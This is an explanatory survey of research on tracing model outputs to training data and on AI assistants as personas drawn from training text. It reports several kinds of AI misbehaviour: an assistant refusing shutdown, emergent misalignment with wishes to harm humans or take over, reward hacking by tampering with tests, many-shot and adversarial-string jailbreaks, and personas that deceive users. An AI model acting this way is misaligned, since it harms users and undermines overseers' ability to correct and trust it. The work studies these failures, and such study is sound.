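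These results show that a passage can influence an output without sharing its wording, and that shared wording doesn't guarantee influence. Grosse and colleagues found that a passage had a noticeable influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before the phrases related to the response. Given this pattern, a sentence that names George Washington before his office would do little to help a model complete "The first President of the United States was", although a search engine would rank it highly.

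Influence was also spread across many passages. An influence of 1 means that one more copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the whole response by about 2.7. For the eight queries whose influence distributions Grosse and colleagues plotted, no passage reached 1 and few exceeded 0.1. The most influential 1% of passages (100,000 of 10 million) accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence. They conclude that typical outputs do not come from memorising a handful of documents.

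The researchers chose which examples to print. They skipped passages whose influence came from only a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant, and they could not tell whether such cases were errors of the method. They also studied smaller models than the assistant that wrote many of the responses, and examined only pretraining. They therefore describe their results as showing how a response came to be in the model's initial repertoire, not why the finished assistant gave it rather than another. This supports a modest form of the repertoire claim. Hardly anyone reading the corpus would have predicted that the precedent for the shutdown refusal would be a mixture of fiction and survival stories.

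### Facts and procedures

Ruis and colleagues focused on the contrast between recalling facts and solving problems. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. For each model, they wrote 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions and scored 5 million documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) for their influence on the model's full response. The reasoning questions covered two-step sums such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line between two points, and simple equations. The researchers used only types of problem that a model solved at least 80% of the time.

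They then looked for the answer to each question in its 500 most influential documents, the top 0.01%. For factual questions, they found it in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger, which was asked harder questions. For reasoning questions, they found it in 7.4% of cases for the smaller model and none for the larger, even though they counted an answer as found if its steps were scattered over several documents.

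The influential documents for reasoning questions tended instead to show how to do that type of problem. For questions about slopes, the top 100 documents included a formula or code for calculating a slope in 16 of 20 cases for the smaller model and in all 20 for the larger. One was a JavaScript function that divides the difference in y by the difference in x. Ruis and colleagues call this procedural knowledge, meaning information about how to reach a solution, either as a general description or as the same procedure applied to other numbers. A document that was influential for one slope question also tended to be influential for others, which was rarely true of factual questions. To check whether similar wording explained this, the researchers repeated the test on questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning, and mostly found no such correlation.

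The absence of answers from the top-ranked documents is weaker evidence than the shared procedures, because an answer can rank highly only if it is in the sample. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found steps of the answer in documents outside the top 500, which suggests that the model relied little on those documents. For slopes and equations, they found only three such steps, so the sample may have contained hardly any answers to rank. They acknowledge that the model might also rely on rare documents that a sample of 2.5 billion tokens missed, but they consider this unlikely for such simple mathematics.

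If they are right, a forecaster needs to count worked examples of the procedure, with any numbers, rather than appearances of a particular sum. This is compatible with the strong effect of number frequency on GPT-J's multiplication, because GPT-J had only partly learned to multiply, whereas Ruis and colleagues chose problems that their models had mastered.

### Stating a fact and helping a model recall it

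When a model answers a factual question, the most influential training documents are often not the ones that state the fact. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) found that an influence method called TrackStar was worse than BM25 at finding passages that state the fact. Many influential passages supported the answer indirectly, by making a name or a kind of relation more probable in general. For instance, a passage that mentions Paris alongside other capitals makes "Paris" a more likely answer to any question about a capital.

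The influence scores might be wrong, or the model might really depend on passages that don't state the fact. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish these explanations. They removed every training sentence they could find with a certain property, then trained one model on the full corpus and another on what was left. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The removed sentences must have made the difference on these items, so a good attribution method should give those sentences high scores. The models were small, with designs copied from GPT-2 and at most 5.6 billion tokens of training text.

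Four of the properties were grammatical, including agreement between a pronoun and its subject, as in "The boy hurt himself" rather than "The boy hurt herself". The researchers ranked training sentences by how much more they supported the correct version than the incorrect one, then checked how many of the top ten had the property. At best, 86% of the top ten had it for sentences such as "There are few cars", about half for two other constructions, and 30% for pronoun agreement. Many of the remaining sentences were still relevant. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" lacks the construction but links a boy with a masculine pronoun.

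For facts, the share was at most 35% with one corpus and 26% with the other, English Wikipedia. That is far above chance, because sentences that mention both the subject and the answer are very rare, but it is too low to treat the top of the list as the model's sources. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the ten most influential sentences mentioned only one of the two names, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Fragments with no main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22%. This looks like a fault of the method, as the fragments probably scored well because the researchers adjusted the scores in a way that favours very short texts.

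Of the 3,221 facts that its corpus supported, the full Wikipedia model got about 660 right. More surprisingly, a second model, trained without the relevant sentences, still got about 400 of those 660 right. It was choosing from a list of candidates, and some statements of the facts probably slipped through the filter. Even so, Chang and colleagues' finding can't be due only to bad scores. Small models seem to get many factual questions right from indirect evidence about which answers are likely, so their answers depend less closely on the text than the document counts for quiz questions suggest.

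### How accurate are the estimates?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. They attribute this partly to the approximation of the Hessian matrix and to uncertainty over whether fine-tuning has reached a minimum. A more basic problem, they argue, is that the size of a change in a model's parameters is not a reliable guide to how much its behaviour changes.

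Some newer methods follow the training run step by step, so they don't have to assume that it ended at a minimum of the loss. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured these methods' errors directly. They left one example out of one training step, reran the rest of the training, and recorded how the model's loss on a test item changed. They repeated this for many examples to get a true ranking of the examples' effects, which they could compare with the estimated ranking.

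Much of the error arose because existing formulas assume that training moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient. Nearly all modern models use AdamW, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales the step for each parameter. Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW, and its rankings were more accurate in every setting. The table gives some of their rank correlations, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation.

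| Model and training text | Learning rate | Older formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, example responses | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, example responses | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The remaining error grew with the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and with the number of steps after the example, because small errors at each step add up. If the same holds in pretraining, which is much longer than any of these runs, estimates will be least reliable for documents used early in training. The studies of Anthropic's and Cohere's models used formulas that do not account for the course of training, so these figures do not measure the errors in those studies.

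The choice of method also affects which documents rank as most influential. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve methods on seven fine-tuned models. The methods used gradients, the models' internal states, or text similarity as measured by a separate model or by shared words. Methods that used the same kind of information agreed moderately well, but agreement between different kinds was low and varied with the task. A list of "influential documents" therefore means little unless the researcher specifies the method used.

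The scores still have some value. Ruis and colleagues tested theirs on a 7-billion-parameter model by deleting the highest-scoring documents from its fine-tuning data and retraining it. The model's accuracy fell significantly more than when they deleted the same number of documents at random.

### Acting on the scores

A stronger test of the scores is whether someone can use them to change what a model learns. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) did this for induction heads, which are components inside a transformer, instead of for an output. Induction heads continue repeated patterns. If "A B" has occurred earlier in the text and "A" comes up again, an induction head raises the probability of "B". The researchers used the four smallest Pythia models (14 to 160 million parameters) and scored all the training text from the period when induction heads form. They replaced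 the usual query in the formula with a measure of how well the head continues repeated patterns.

They then repeated that part of training without the highest-scoring passages, at most 10% of the total, and the heads formed later or were weaker. Adding extra copies of those passages made the heads form sooner. Leaving out or copying the same number of random passages had almost no effect. The most influential passages were highly repetitive, and included LaTeX and XML markup, database records and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". Many developers would filter out some of this text as rubbish.

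However, the models with passages removed and the models with extra copies ended up with heads of similar strength. Induction heads still developed when the researchers masked 95% of the passages. The selected text affected when the heads formed, but their formation did not depend on any small set of documents, because being able to continue a repetition helps a model predict almost any ordinary text.

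Chen and colleagues also used their explanation to predict what kind of new text would strengthen the heads. They had another language model describe the patterns in the passages that most influenced the 14-million-parameter model and write programs to generate new text with the same patterns. Adding this synthetic text strengthened the heads by 10% to 16% in all four models by the end of the period. In the largest model, it worked better than text based on that model's own influential passages.

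Selecting whole documents can be much less precise than selecting individual tokens. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues scored documents for their influence on toxic output from a 160-million-parameter model. Dropping the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Dropping half of them reduced it by a third but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The scores failed to separate toxic passages from harmless ones that contained common function words or a few odd tokens. Suppressing selected tokens instead of whole documents reduced toxicity by a factor of four to ten.

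Better queries also improve tracing. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue that using a single response as the query favours documents with similar wording, even when the researcher is interested in a broad trait. They instead measured influence on a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait such as malice. They fine-tuned models on small datasets in which half the examples were harmful or wrong, removed the examples with the highest influence scores and trained again. This reduced the trait more than removing examples chosen by ordinary influence functions.

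### Explaining and forecasting

In its usual form, an influence function can't predict a model's behavior from the training text alone. It also requires a trained model's parameters and a response to explain. Researchers can score a response that the model has not yet given, but they must think of it first. The Hal passage, for instance, became informative only after an assistant had refused to be shut down.

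Researchers can use attribution to find a possible rule about the data and then test it on another model, as Chen and colleagues did with repetitive text. Matlin and colleagues, in a position paper with no new experiments, argue that this should be attribution's main use. They point out that documents that contributed in the past may not be useful next, since the model may have already learned all it can from them. They would abandon their position if rules derived from attribution did no better than methods of choosing data that need fewer resources, with the same total resources given to each approach. They say researchers have yet to make this comparison. The successful predictions so far concern models of at most a few billion parameters or small fine-tuning sets, and mostly a single component or trait, which is far from forecasting how a large assistant will respond to a new situation.

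Tracing is harder for outsiders because searching for matches requires the training documents, and calculating influence also requires the model's parameters. The studies by Grosse and Ruis and their colleagues used private corpora at Anthropic and Cohere, so nobody outside those companies can fully repeat them. Independent researchers have to work with open models such as Pythia and OLMo, or train small ones themselves. They can use a public corpus to estimate how often a fact appears in a private one, but not to show which documents influenced a particular answer from a model trained on different data. If a developer publishes neither its assistant's training data nor its parameters, only the developer can do the tracing, and the computation required would force even the developer to work from a sample.

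## Are AI assistants characters learned from the training text?

Grosse and colleagues looked for the training passages that most influenced an assistant's refusal to be shut down. For their largest model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene about a spaceship's computer. One explanation is that an AI assistant is a character that a language model has put together from the people and machines in its training text. A forecaster who accepts this would focus less on how often a behaviour appears in the text and more on what sort of character behaves that way.

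### The model as a set of laws

A writer called janus published the best-known early version of this idea in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Writers on AI safety had mostly sorted future systems into agents that pursue a goal, oracles that answer questions truthfully, genies that carry out orders, and tools that do one job. A base model, which janus called a simulator, can imitate all of these, but training rewards it only for predicting text.

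The name "simulator" refers to the way a text grows token by token. In janus's analogy, the text so far is the state of a small world, and the model is the laws of physics that move it from one moment to the next. The characters in the text, which janus called simulacra, are products of those laws. A failed exam is evidence about what the student knows, not about the laws of physics. Similarly, a wrong answer from a language model may show only that the prompt called for a character who would get it wrong.

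On this view, the model and its characters need not share any goals. When a novel has a hero and a villain, the loss rewards the model for predicting both, including the villain's defeat. Pretraining also never uses the model's own predictions to continue a text, so it can't reward the model for steering a story towards a predictable ending or for keeping a character alive. janus concluded that a model trained on prediction can produce characters with any goals and any level of skill up to the model's own.

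janus claimed only that the model has learned how texts develop, though some readers took this to mean that it contains a running copy of the world that produced the text. Critics then objected that almost any system that works step by step is a simulator in this sense, so the label is of little use for predicting what a model will do. One defender answered with an example from chess. Given the first 20 moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen, a good enough text predictor would continue in his style, whereas AlphaZero, which learned chess by reinforcement learning, would play the strongest moves it could find.

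### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

The AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a model whose characters come from human writing doesn't have to be limited to the writers' abilities, because predicting text can be harder than writing it. For example, a web page might list the product of two prime numbers followed by the primes themselves, such as 8633, 89, 97. The writer only had to multiply 89 by 97. A model reading from left to right has to factor 8633 to predict the primes, and nobody knows how to factor very large numbers of this kind in a reasonable time. Similarly, scientists learn their results from an experiment, but a model has to predict the results section of their paper without one.

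Yudkowsky argues that people make mistakes without trying, but a model needs a lot of information about a particular person to predict which mistakes that person will make. He compares the model to an actress who accurately portrays someone's errors without being as prone to error herself. He concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if models solved it by thinking as humans do.

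Several readers accepted only part of this argument. The examples show that doing the task perfectly takes more than human ability, which is the narrower claim Yudkowsky defended in later discussion. They don't show that any actual model will become much better at the task than people, because that depends on the model's design and training as well as on what the loss rewards. The task's difficulty also doesn't establish what method a model uses to do it, so Yudkowsky needs a further argument for his conclusion that GPTs are not simulators.

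The actress analogy is compatible with janus's view, which also allows a model to be more capable than any character it produces. The repertoire claim is therefore better read as being about behavior than ability. A model could draw all its characters from human text and still predict things that none of the people who wrote that text could.

### The persona selection model

janus was writing mainly about base models. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply the idea to finished assistants. The essay appeared on an Anthropic blog, and its authors say that the basic idea is not new. They make two claims:

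- During pretraining, a language model learns to simulate many personas, based on real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AI systems.
- Post-training refines one persona, the Assistant, and this is mainly what users interact with.

The Assistant is a character in a dialogue, distinct from the model that produces its words. Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, as one would to a character in a novel, but risky to attribute them to the model.

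They treat each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. Their rule is to ask what sort of character would give this response in this context, and to expect training to make the Assistant more like that character. In its strictest form, the rule is an application of Bayes' rule. If h is a hypothesis about the Assistant's character, x the prompt and y the response that the model is trained to give, then

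P(h | x, y) ∝ P(h) × P(y | x, h).

The first factor on the right is how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand, which depends on pretraining and any earlier post-training. The second is how likely such a character is to respond this way. Marks and colleagues consider the strict form somewhat too strong because post-training also teaches new things, such as the format Claude uses to call software tools, which no character in the pretraining text knew.

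The result is a range of possible Assistants, which the conversation can narrow further. This may explain many-shot jailbreaks, in which a user fills the prompt with invented examples of the Assistant complying with harmful requests. On this explanation, so many examples are overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything.

### Assistants that talk as if they were human

The simplest evidence that assistants are characters learned from the training text is that they sometimes talk as if they were human. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Post-training seems unlikely to reward any of this, but a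 model that draws on human characters could easily produce it.

Assistants also imitate fictional machines. Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, then let the model continue. The model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in stories about AI taking over the world. This shows that the model knows the example and will use it for the Assistant. It is poor evidence about what the Assistant does by default, because the researchers had already supplied the idea of a secret goal and the model only filled in what it was.

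Such examples also don't show which text the habit came from. Recent pretraining data contain plenty of writing by and about earlier assistants, and Marks and colleagues think that models' expressions of emotion may largely copy those assistants. If so, the training text still predicts the behaviour, but developers had already shaped the character that the model copies.

### Emergent misalignment

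Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train a model on one narrow behaviour and see what else changes. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code. In one training example, a user asks for the missing lines of a medical app, and the response reads patients' insurance details with a function that is unsafe for data from untrusted sources, without warning the user. After this training, the models sometimes expressed a wish to harm humans or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Malicious answers in these conversations remained rare, but they were more common than before the training.

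The table uses invented numbers to illustrate how the rule explains this. The second column gives the probabilities the model starts with for three hypotheses about what kind of character the Assistant is. The third column gives how often each character would slip such a flaw into ordinary work.

| Character | Before training | Chance of inserting the flaw | After one example | After two examples |
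|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful professional | 90% | 0.1% | 12% | 0.1% |
| Careless professional | 9% | 5% | 61% | 36% |
| Saboteur | 1% | 20% | 27% | 64% |

After one example, carelessness is still the most likely explanation, but the probability of a saboteur has risen from 1% to 27%. Saboteurs tend to be malicious in other ways too, so malicious answers become more likely on every subject.

By the same arithmetic, the strict form predicts that a few more examples would make the saboteur almost certain, but the real models mostly went on giving harmless answers. Either fine-tuning updates the hypotheses much less than Bayes' rule requires, or the best-fitting character sabotages code but otherwise behaves normally. A forecaster who knew only that insecure code suggests malice could have predicted the direction of the change but not its size.

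In related experiments, the link between the training examples and the new behaviour is more specific. Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, saying for instance that the United States has 38 states. They trained another model to respond like the good Terminator of the second film. When told that the year was 1984, the year in which the first film is set, it behaved like that film's murderous Terminator instead. A general decline in the models' quality would not explain either result.

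### Asking for the insecure code

The rule also predicts how to prevent emergent misalignment. If the user explicitly asks for insecure code, writing it is almost no evidence about the writer's character. Suppose all three characters in the table would comply 90% of the time. The second factor in the formula is then the same for each, so the probabilities stay at 90%, 9% and 1%. When researchers kept the same insecure code and changed only the prompts so that they asked for it, the models did not become broadly misaligned. This technique is called inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play rather than for bullying.

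The code was the same in both cases, so this result counts against the idea that insecure code is harmful to learn from in any context. It is less decisive for the persona view, because the model might only have learned to write insecure code on request. That habit would not show up without the request, whatever the model had inferred about the Assistant's character. A harder test would repeat the request in the middle of an unrelated conversation and check whether the rest of the Assistant's behaviour changes too.

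### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers have tested whether post-training builds the Assistant from scratch or reuses the model's internal workings for characters in books. They looked at activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Autoencoders fitted to a base model usually still work on the finished assistant, so most of the concepts seem to survive post-training.

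Three studies from 2025, which Marks and colleagues summarise, concern personas directly:

- Wang and colleagues compared the features of GPT-4o before and after training that caused emergent misalignment. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", controlled the effect most strongly. Strengthening it made misaligned answers more common, and suppressing it made them less common. In pretraining documents, the same feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters.
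- Chen and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied induction heads) found persona vectors, which are directions in the activations that correspond to traits such as evil, flattery or a tendency to make things up. Fine-tuning and prompts both move a model along these directions, and adding a direction to the activations produces the trait.
- Lu and colleagues found an "Assistant axis", a direction that measures how much a model is behaving as an AI assistant. Pushing a model towards the other end made it seem to forget that it was one, and emotional conversations made it drift that way without any pushing. The same axis exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional human characters.

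The toxic persona and the Assistant axis are the best evidence that AI assistants are characters learned from the training text, because they link an assistant's behaviour to features the model also uses for ordinary text. When researchers changed these features, the behaviour changed too, so the link is more than a correlation.

Marks and colleagues caution that features from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features that post-training creates. If so, researchers would mostly find reused features even if new ones strongly influenced behaviour. In one study, features that exist only in post-trained models made up less than 1% of the total, but a small share of features can have a large influence on behaviour. For example, some of the new features relate to refusing requests, and a refusal determines the whole response.

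### Errors that no person makes

Assistants sometimes behave unlike any character in a book. Models that are good at advanced mathematics have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and miscounted the r's in "strawberry". When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed in its reasoning that it does, but began its answer with "No" before correcting itself. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used an automated search to find strings of apparent nonsense that make models comply with harmful requests, although such a string would give an ordinary helpful character no reason to comply.

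Marks and colleagues reply with an analogy. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not know any better. It would be a mistake to explain the line by asking who the character is only if the number had nothing to do with the character, for instance because it was part of a coded message to the reader. They think the miscounted letters are like the ignorant author's error, because the model itself doesn't know the answer. They treat the nonsense strings as bugs that spoil the model's performance of the Assistant. The search selects strings that make a response begin with agreement, and a character who has just agreed to help will probably go on to do so.

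Each reply is plausible, but together they make the view hard to refute. If human-like behaviour counts as evidence for a persona and everything else counts as a failed attempt to simulate one, no behaviour counts against the view. Measuring the model's ability separately would help. When a model can give the right answer in one setting and its Assistant makes an inhuman error in another, ignorance can't explain the error. The case of 3 + 5 comes close to this, since the correct answer was already in the model's reasoning. The explanation proposed for that case is instead that the model had conflicting beliefs about the Assistant, as someone who is knowledgeable but also says "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic.

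Frequencies in the training text might explain the same error without any character. A reader of the essay pointed out that most equations of the form X + Y = Z are false, which would make "No" a good first guess, although this may not hold for the equations people actually ask about. McCoy and colleagues' work on shift ciphers provides a better-established example. GPT-4's strangest mistakes on these ciphers were sentences common in ordinary writing, and the researchers predicted such mistakes without considering who was supposed to be speaking.

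Another reader suggested that a nonsense string might lead the model to portray the Assistant as a character who gives in, rather than disrupt the portrayal. Researchers could use the Assistant axis to compare the two explanations. If the string changes the character, the activations should move along the axis before the first word of the response. If it disrupts the portrayal, they may not move until the response has begun with agreement.

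### Would the opposite result have counted too?

One critic complained that the persona selection model explains results after the fact. Most insecure code is written by well-meaning people who don't know much about security. If the fine-tuned models had stayed harmless, the critic argued, supporters could have said the models had correctly inferred that the programmer was clumsy.

One author replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary carelessness, and estimated that about a sixth of them insert an unrequested command that gives every user full access to a file. The critic answered that programmers in a hurry do this too. The author also argued that the rarity of malicious programmers doesn't matter, because the prediction is only that malicious behaviour will become more common than it was. In the table above, the saboteur's share rises sharply, although the careless professional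 is still more likely after one example. This is a good answer on the direction of the effect, but it would be more convincing if someone had written down the prediction before the results were known. The critic conceded that the archaic bird names are harder to explain away.

The essay does contain predictions that others could test. A developer who wants an assistant to keep its instructions confidential can train it to say either that it doesn't know them or that it can't reveal them. The first response is a lie, so Marks and colleagues expect that training on it will make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things. Similarly, they warn that training an assistant to deny having emotions could produce a character that hides its emotions, not one without any. If either kind of training changed only the responses it targeted, that would be evidence against the rule.

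Other critics doubt that assistants are as human-like as the essay suggests. An assistant can write a file of working code in one pass without getting tired, and it may begin its next session with no memory of it. One reader expected a language model trained on an alien civilisation's writings to behave more like existing language models than existing models behave like people. Another answered that much depends on the question, because a model trained only on Klingon text could not predict how a human would respond to a moral dilemma. The training text seems to be a better guide to an assistant's tastes and judgements than to its memory or stamina, which depend on how engineers built and deployed the system.

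### The coin-flip experiment

Marks and colleagues also ran an experiment showing that post-training can affect more than what the Assistant says. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to flip a coin. If the coin lands heads, the Assistant must calculate the chance of rolling a total of seven with two dice. If it lands tails, the Assistant must write a program that calculates how to poison a city's water supply most harmfully. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model has to continue it. The model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%.

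Anthropic had found earlier that the dice problem was among the model's most preferred tasks and the poisoning program among its least preferred. To check that the result was not due to chance or a bias towards the word "heads", the researchers paired each of five preferred tasks with each of five dispreferred ones. They tested each pair with the preferred task assigned to heads and then to tails, making 50 versions. The finished model systematically favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task, while its base model usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

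The finished model's answer is a poor prediction of text. Counting only heads and tails, it gives heads a probability of 98.9% and tails 1.1%. If such coins land heads half the time, its average loss is 2.25 nats, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives each side 50%. Post-training has moved the model's predictions far from the frequencies one would expect in the text, and it has done so in the user's part of the dialogue, where the Assistant isn't speaking.

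Similarly, when Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a document on making anthrax, with no dialogue around it, the model always changed the subject. In most cases, though, finished models continue text outside a dialogue much as base models do. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual formatting, it treated them as part of a data file and produced the rest of the file instead of a poem.

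### Does anything besides the Assistant have goals?

The coin-flip result raises the question of whose preferences the model was following. Marks and colleagues describe a range of positions without settling on one. One extreme is named after the shoggoth, a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, which a popular drawing shows wearing a friendly mask.

| View | What has goals besides the Assistant? | Is it enough to understand the Assistant? |
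|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Nothing. The model runs the Assistant much as a computer runs a program. | Yes |
| Router | Perhaps a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to use. | Not entirely |
| Faithful actor | Another persona, which plays the Assistant and stays in character. | Yes |
| Unfaithful actor | Another persona, which bends the part to suit its own ends. | No |
| Narrative | Perhaps the story, which may be heading towards the Assistant's corruption. | No |
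| Shoggoth | The model itself, whose aims may be alien to us. | No |

Both extreme views can explain the coin flips. On the shoggoth view, the model itself has acquired the Assistant's preferences. On the operating system view, the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the model writes. The narrative view can explain them too, since the model may have learned to write stories that turn out as the Assistant would prefer. The experiment therefore can't distinguish between these views, although it rules out the idea that a finished model is still purely a predictor of text. The authors take the unwritten cat poem as evidence against a strong shoggoth, because the model shows no sign of its own goals outside a dialogue. This evidence is fairly weak, because a hidden agent would have little reason to reveal itself in response to a request for a poem.

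The router can be illustrated with two personas, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Suppose developers train a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics, so in the second case neither persona lies, but the system as a whole still deceives the user. Someone who searched the training text for deceitful characters, or the activations for signs of deceit, might miss this. One reader proposed building a detector from cases in which a persona lies and checking whether it also responds to this kind of switching.

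Marks and colleagues give two reasons for expecting personas to account for most of an assistant's goals: post-training may add little that is fundamentally new, and reusing a persona is the easiest way for a model to fit its post-training. Nearly all of that training consists of dialogues, and it rewards behaviour that a helpful, knowledgeable person could show. They compare this reuse to evolution, which made wings and flippers by modifying an existing forelimb. But goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a persona. Networks that had never seen human games have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by reinforcement learning alone.

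The essay leaves open whether personas will explain as much of a model's behavior once post-training is much larger. One reader of the essay expects reinforcement learning to keep changing the Assistant until it no longer resembles any persona in the pretraining text. The Assistant would still have started as a character from that text, but the text would no longer be much help in predicting its behavior.

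## If the training text is changed, does conduct change with it?

Researchers can test whether training text shapes a model's character by changing how the text describes AI systems and checking whether the resulting model behaves differently. Most of these experiments address the worry that writing about misbehaving AI could make models misbehave. Many novels and films feature machines that deceive their makers or refuse to be switched off, and research papers warn about the same behavior. A model trained on this writing might learn to expect such conduct from an AI, then produce it when a prompt says that it is an AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, a name from a 2025 essay by Alex Turner. A system is misaligned if it acts against its developers' intentions and aligned if it acts in line with them.

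### Learning conduct from descriptions

For text about AI to have this effect, a model has to turn descriptions into behaviour, because an article reporting that AI systems lie may contain no lies to imitate. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) showed that models can sometimes do this. They invented seven chatbots, each with its own habit, and fine-tuned models on descriptions of them, such as a statement that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German. They then asked each model how Pangolin would reply to a question about the weather, and counted any reply in German as correct. The prompt did not mention German, the training text contained no replies by Pangolin, and the model could not write out any reasoning first.

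GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, failed when the training text repeated each description in the same words. It succeeded when the researchers included 300 rewordings of each description, and it beat an untrained model even when only 10% of the training examples were rewordings. In a harder version, the prompt named only Pangolin's maker, so the model had to combine two separate statements, and it sometimes succeeded. Larger models did better in both families tested. These models are out of date, but the need for rewording is still relevant because the internet describes rogue AI in many different words.

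*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) studies a behaviour that developers discourage, unlike answering in German, which nothing in GPT-3's training discouraged. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as tampering with the tests that a program has to pass. The Anthropic team had a model write two sets of documents, one claiming that Claude often hacks its rewards and the other that it never does. Neither set contains examples of reward hacking, and both use its vocabulary about equally often, so a difference between models trained on them should come from what the documents claim.

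The largest model in the team's series hacked 4.7% of test tasks before this training. The rate rose to 9.1% after training on documents that said Claude does this, and fell to 3.5% after training on documents that said it doesn't. The pattern did not hold at every model size, and the effect is modest given that the models trained three times on 90 to 150 million tokens of text. The documents denying the behaviour also made the largest model reason about maximising reward in 2.2% of its responses, up from 0.5%, apparently because some of those documents argued that serving the user is the best way to earn reward.

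Whether the documents are about AI also seems to matter. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B, an open base model, on two sets of 5,400 documents. One set presented concern for animals as good practice in general. The other said that helpful, honest and harmless AI systems naturally develop empathy for animals. The model trained on the second set showed noticeably more compassion in a test on animal welfare.

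### Pretraining on different accounts of AI

These experiments all added text to a model that somebody had already pretrained. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, varied the pretraining text itself. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each with 500 billion tokens of pretraining on web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining:

- The unfiltered model learned from the text as it was.
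- For the filtered model, a list of keywords removed most documents about AI (9.3% of the pretraining text), and other documents from the same corpus took their place.
- A third model learned from the unfiltered text plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which an AI makes a misaligned choice.
- A fourth learned from the unfiltered text plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which an AI makes an aligned choice.

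To test the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on writing about AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which is misaligned. The misaligned action usually helps the AI survive, gain resources or escape control. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals while appearing to comply.

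Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles, essays and podcasts. For each one, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents of each kind, in which an AI faces a similar situation and chooses what to do. The documents took the form of research papers, news reports, lectures, science fiction and film summaries. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

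| Text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions | Questions with matching documents, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Before post-training, the aligned documents changed the rate by 36 points, and the effect carried over to questions on which the model had seen no documents. The misaligned documents raised the rate by only six points, and not at all on those held-out questions. The researchers trained each model only once, and their error bars cover differences in prompt wording but not between training runs. The six-point increase could therefore be due to chance, though this is very unlikely for the 36-point change.

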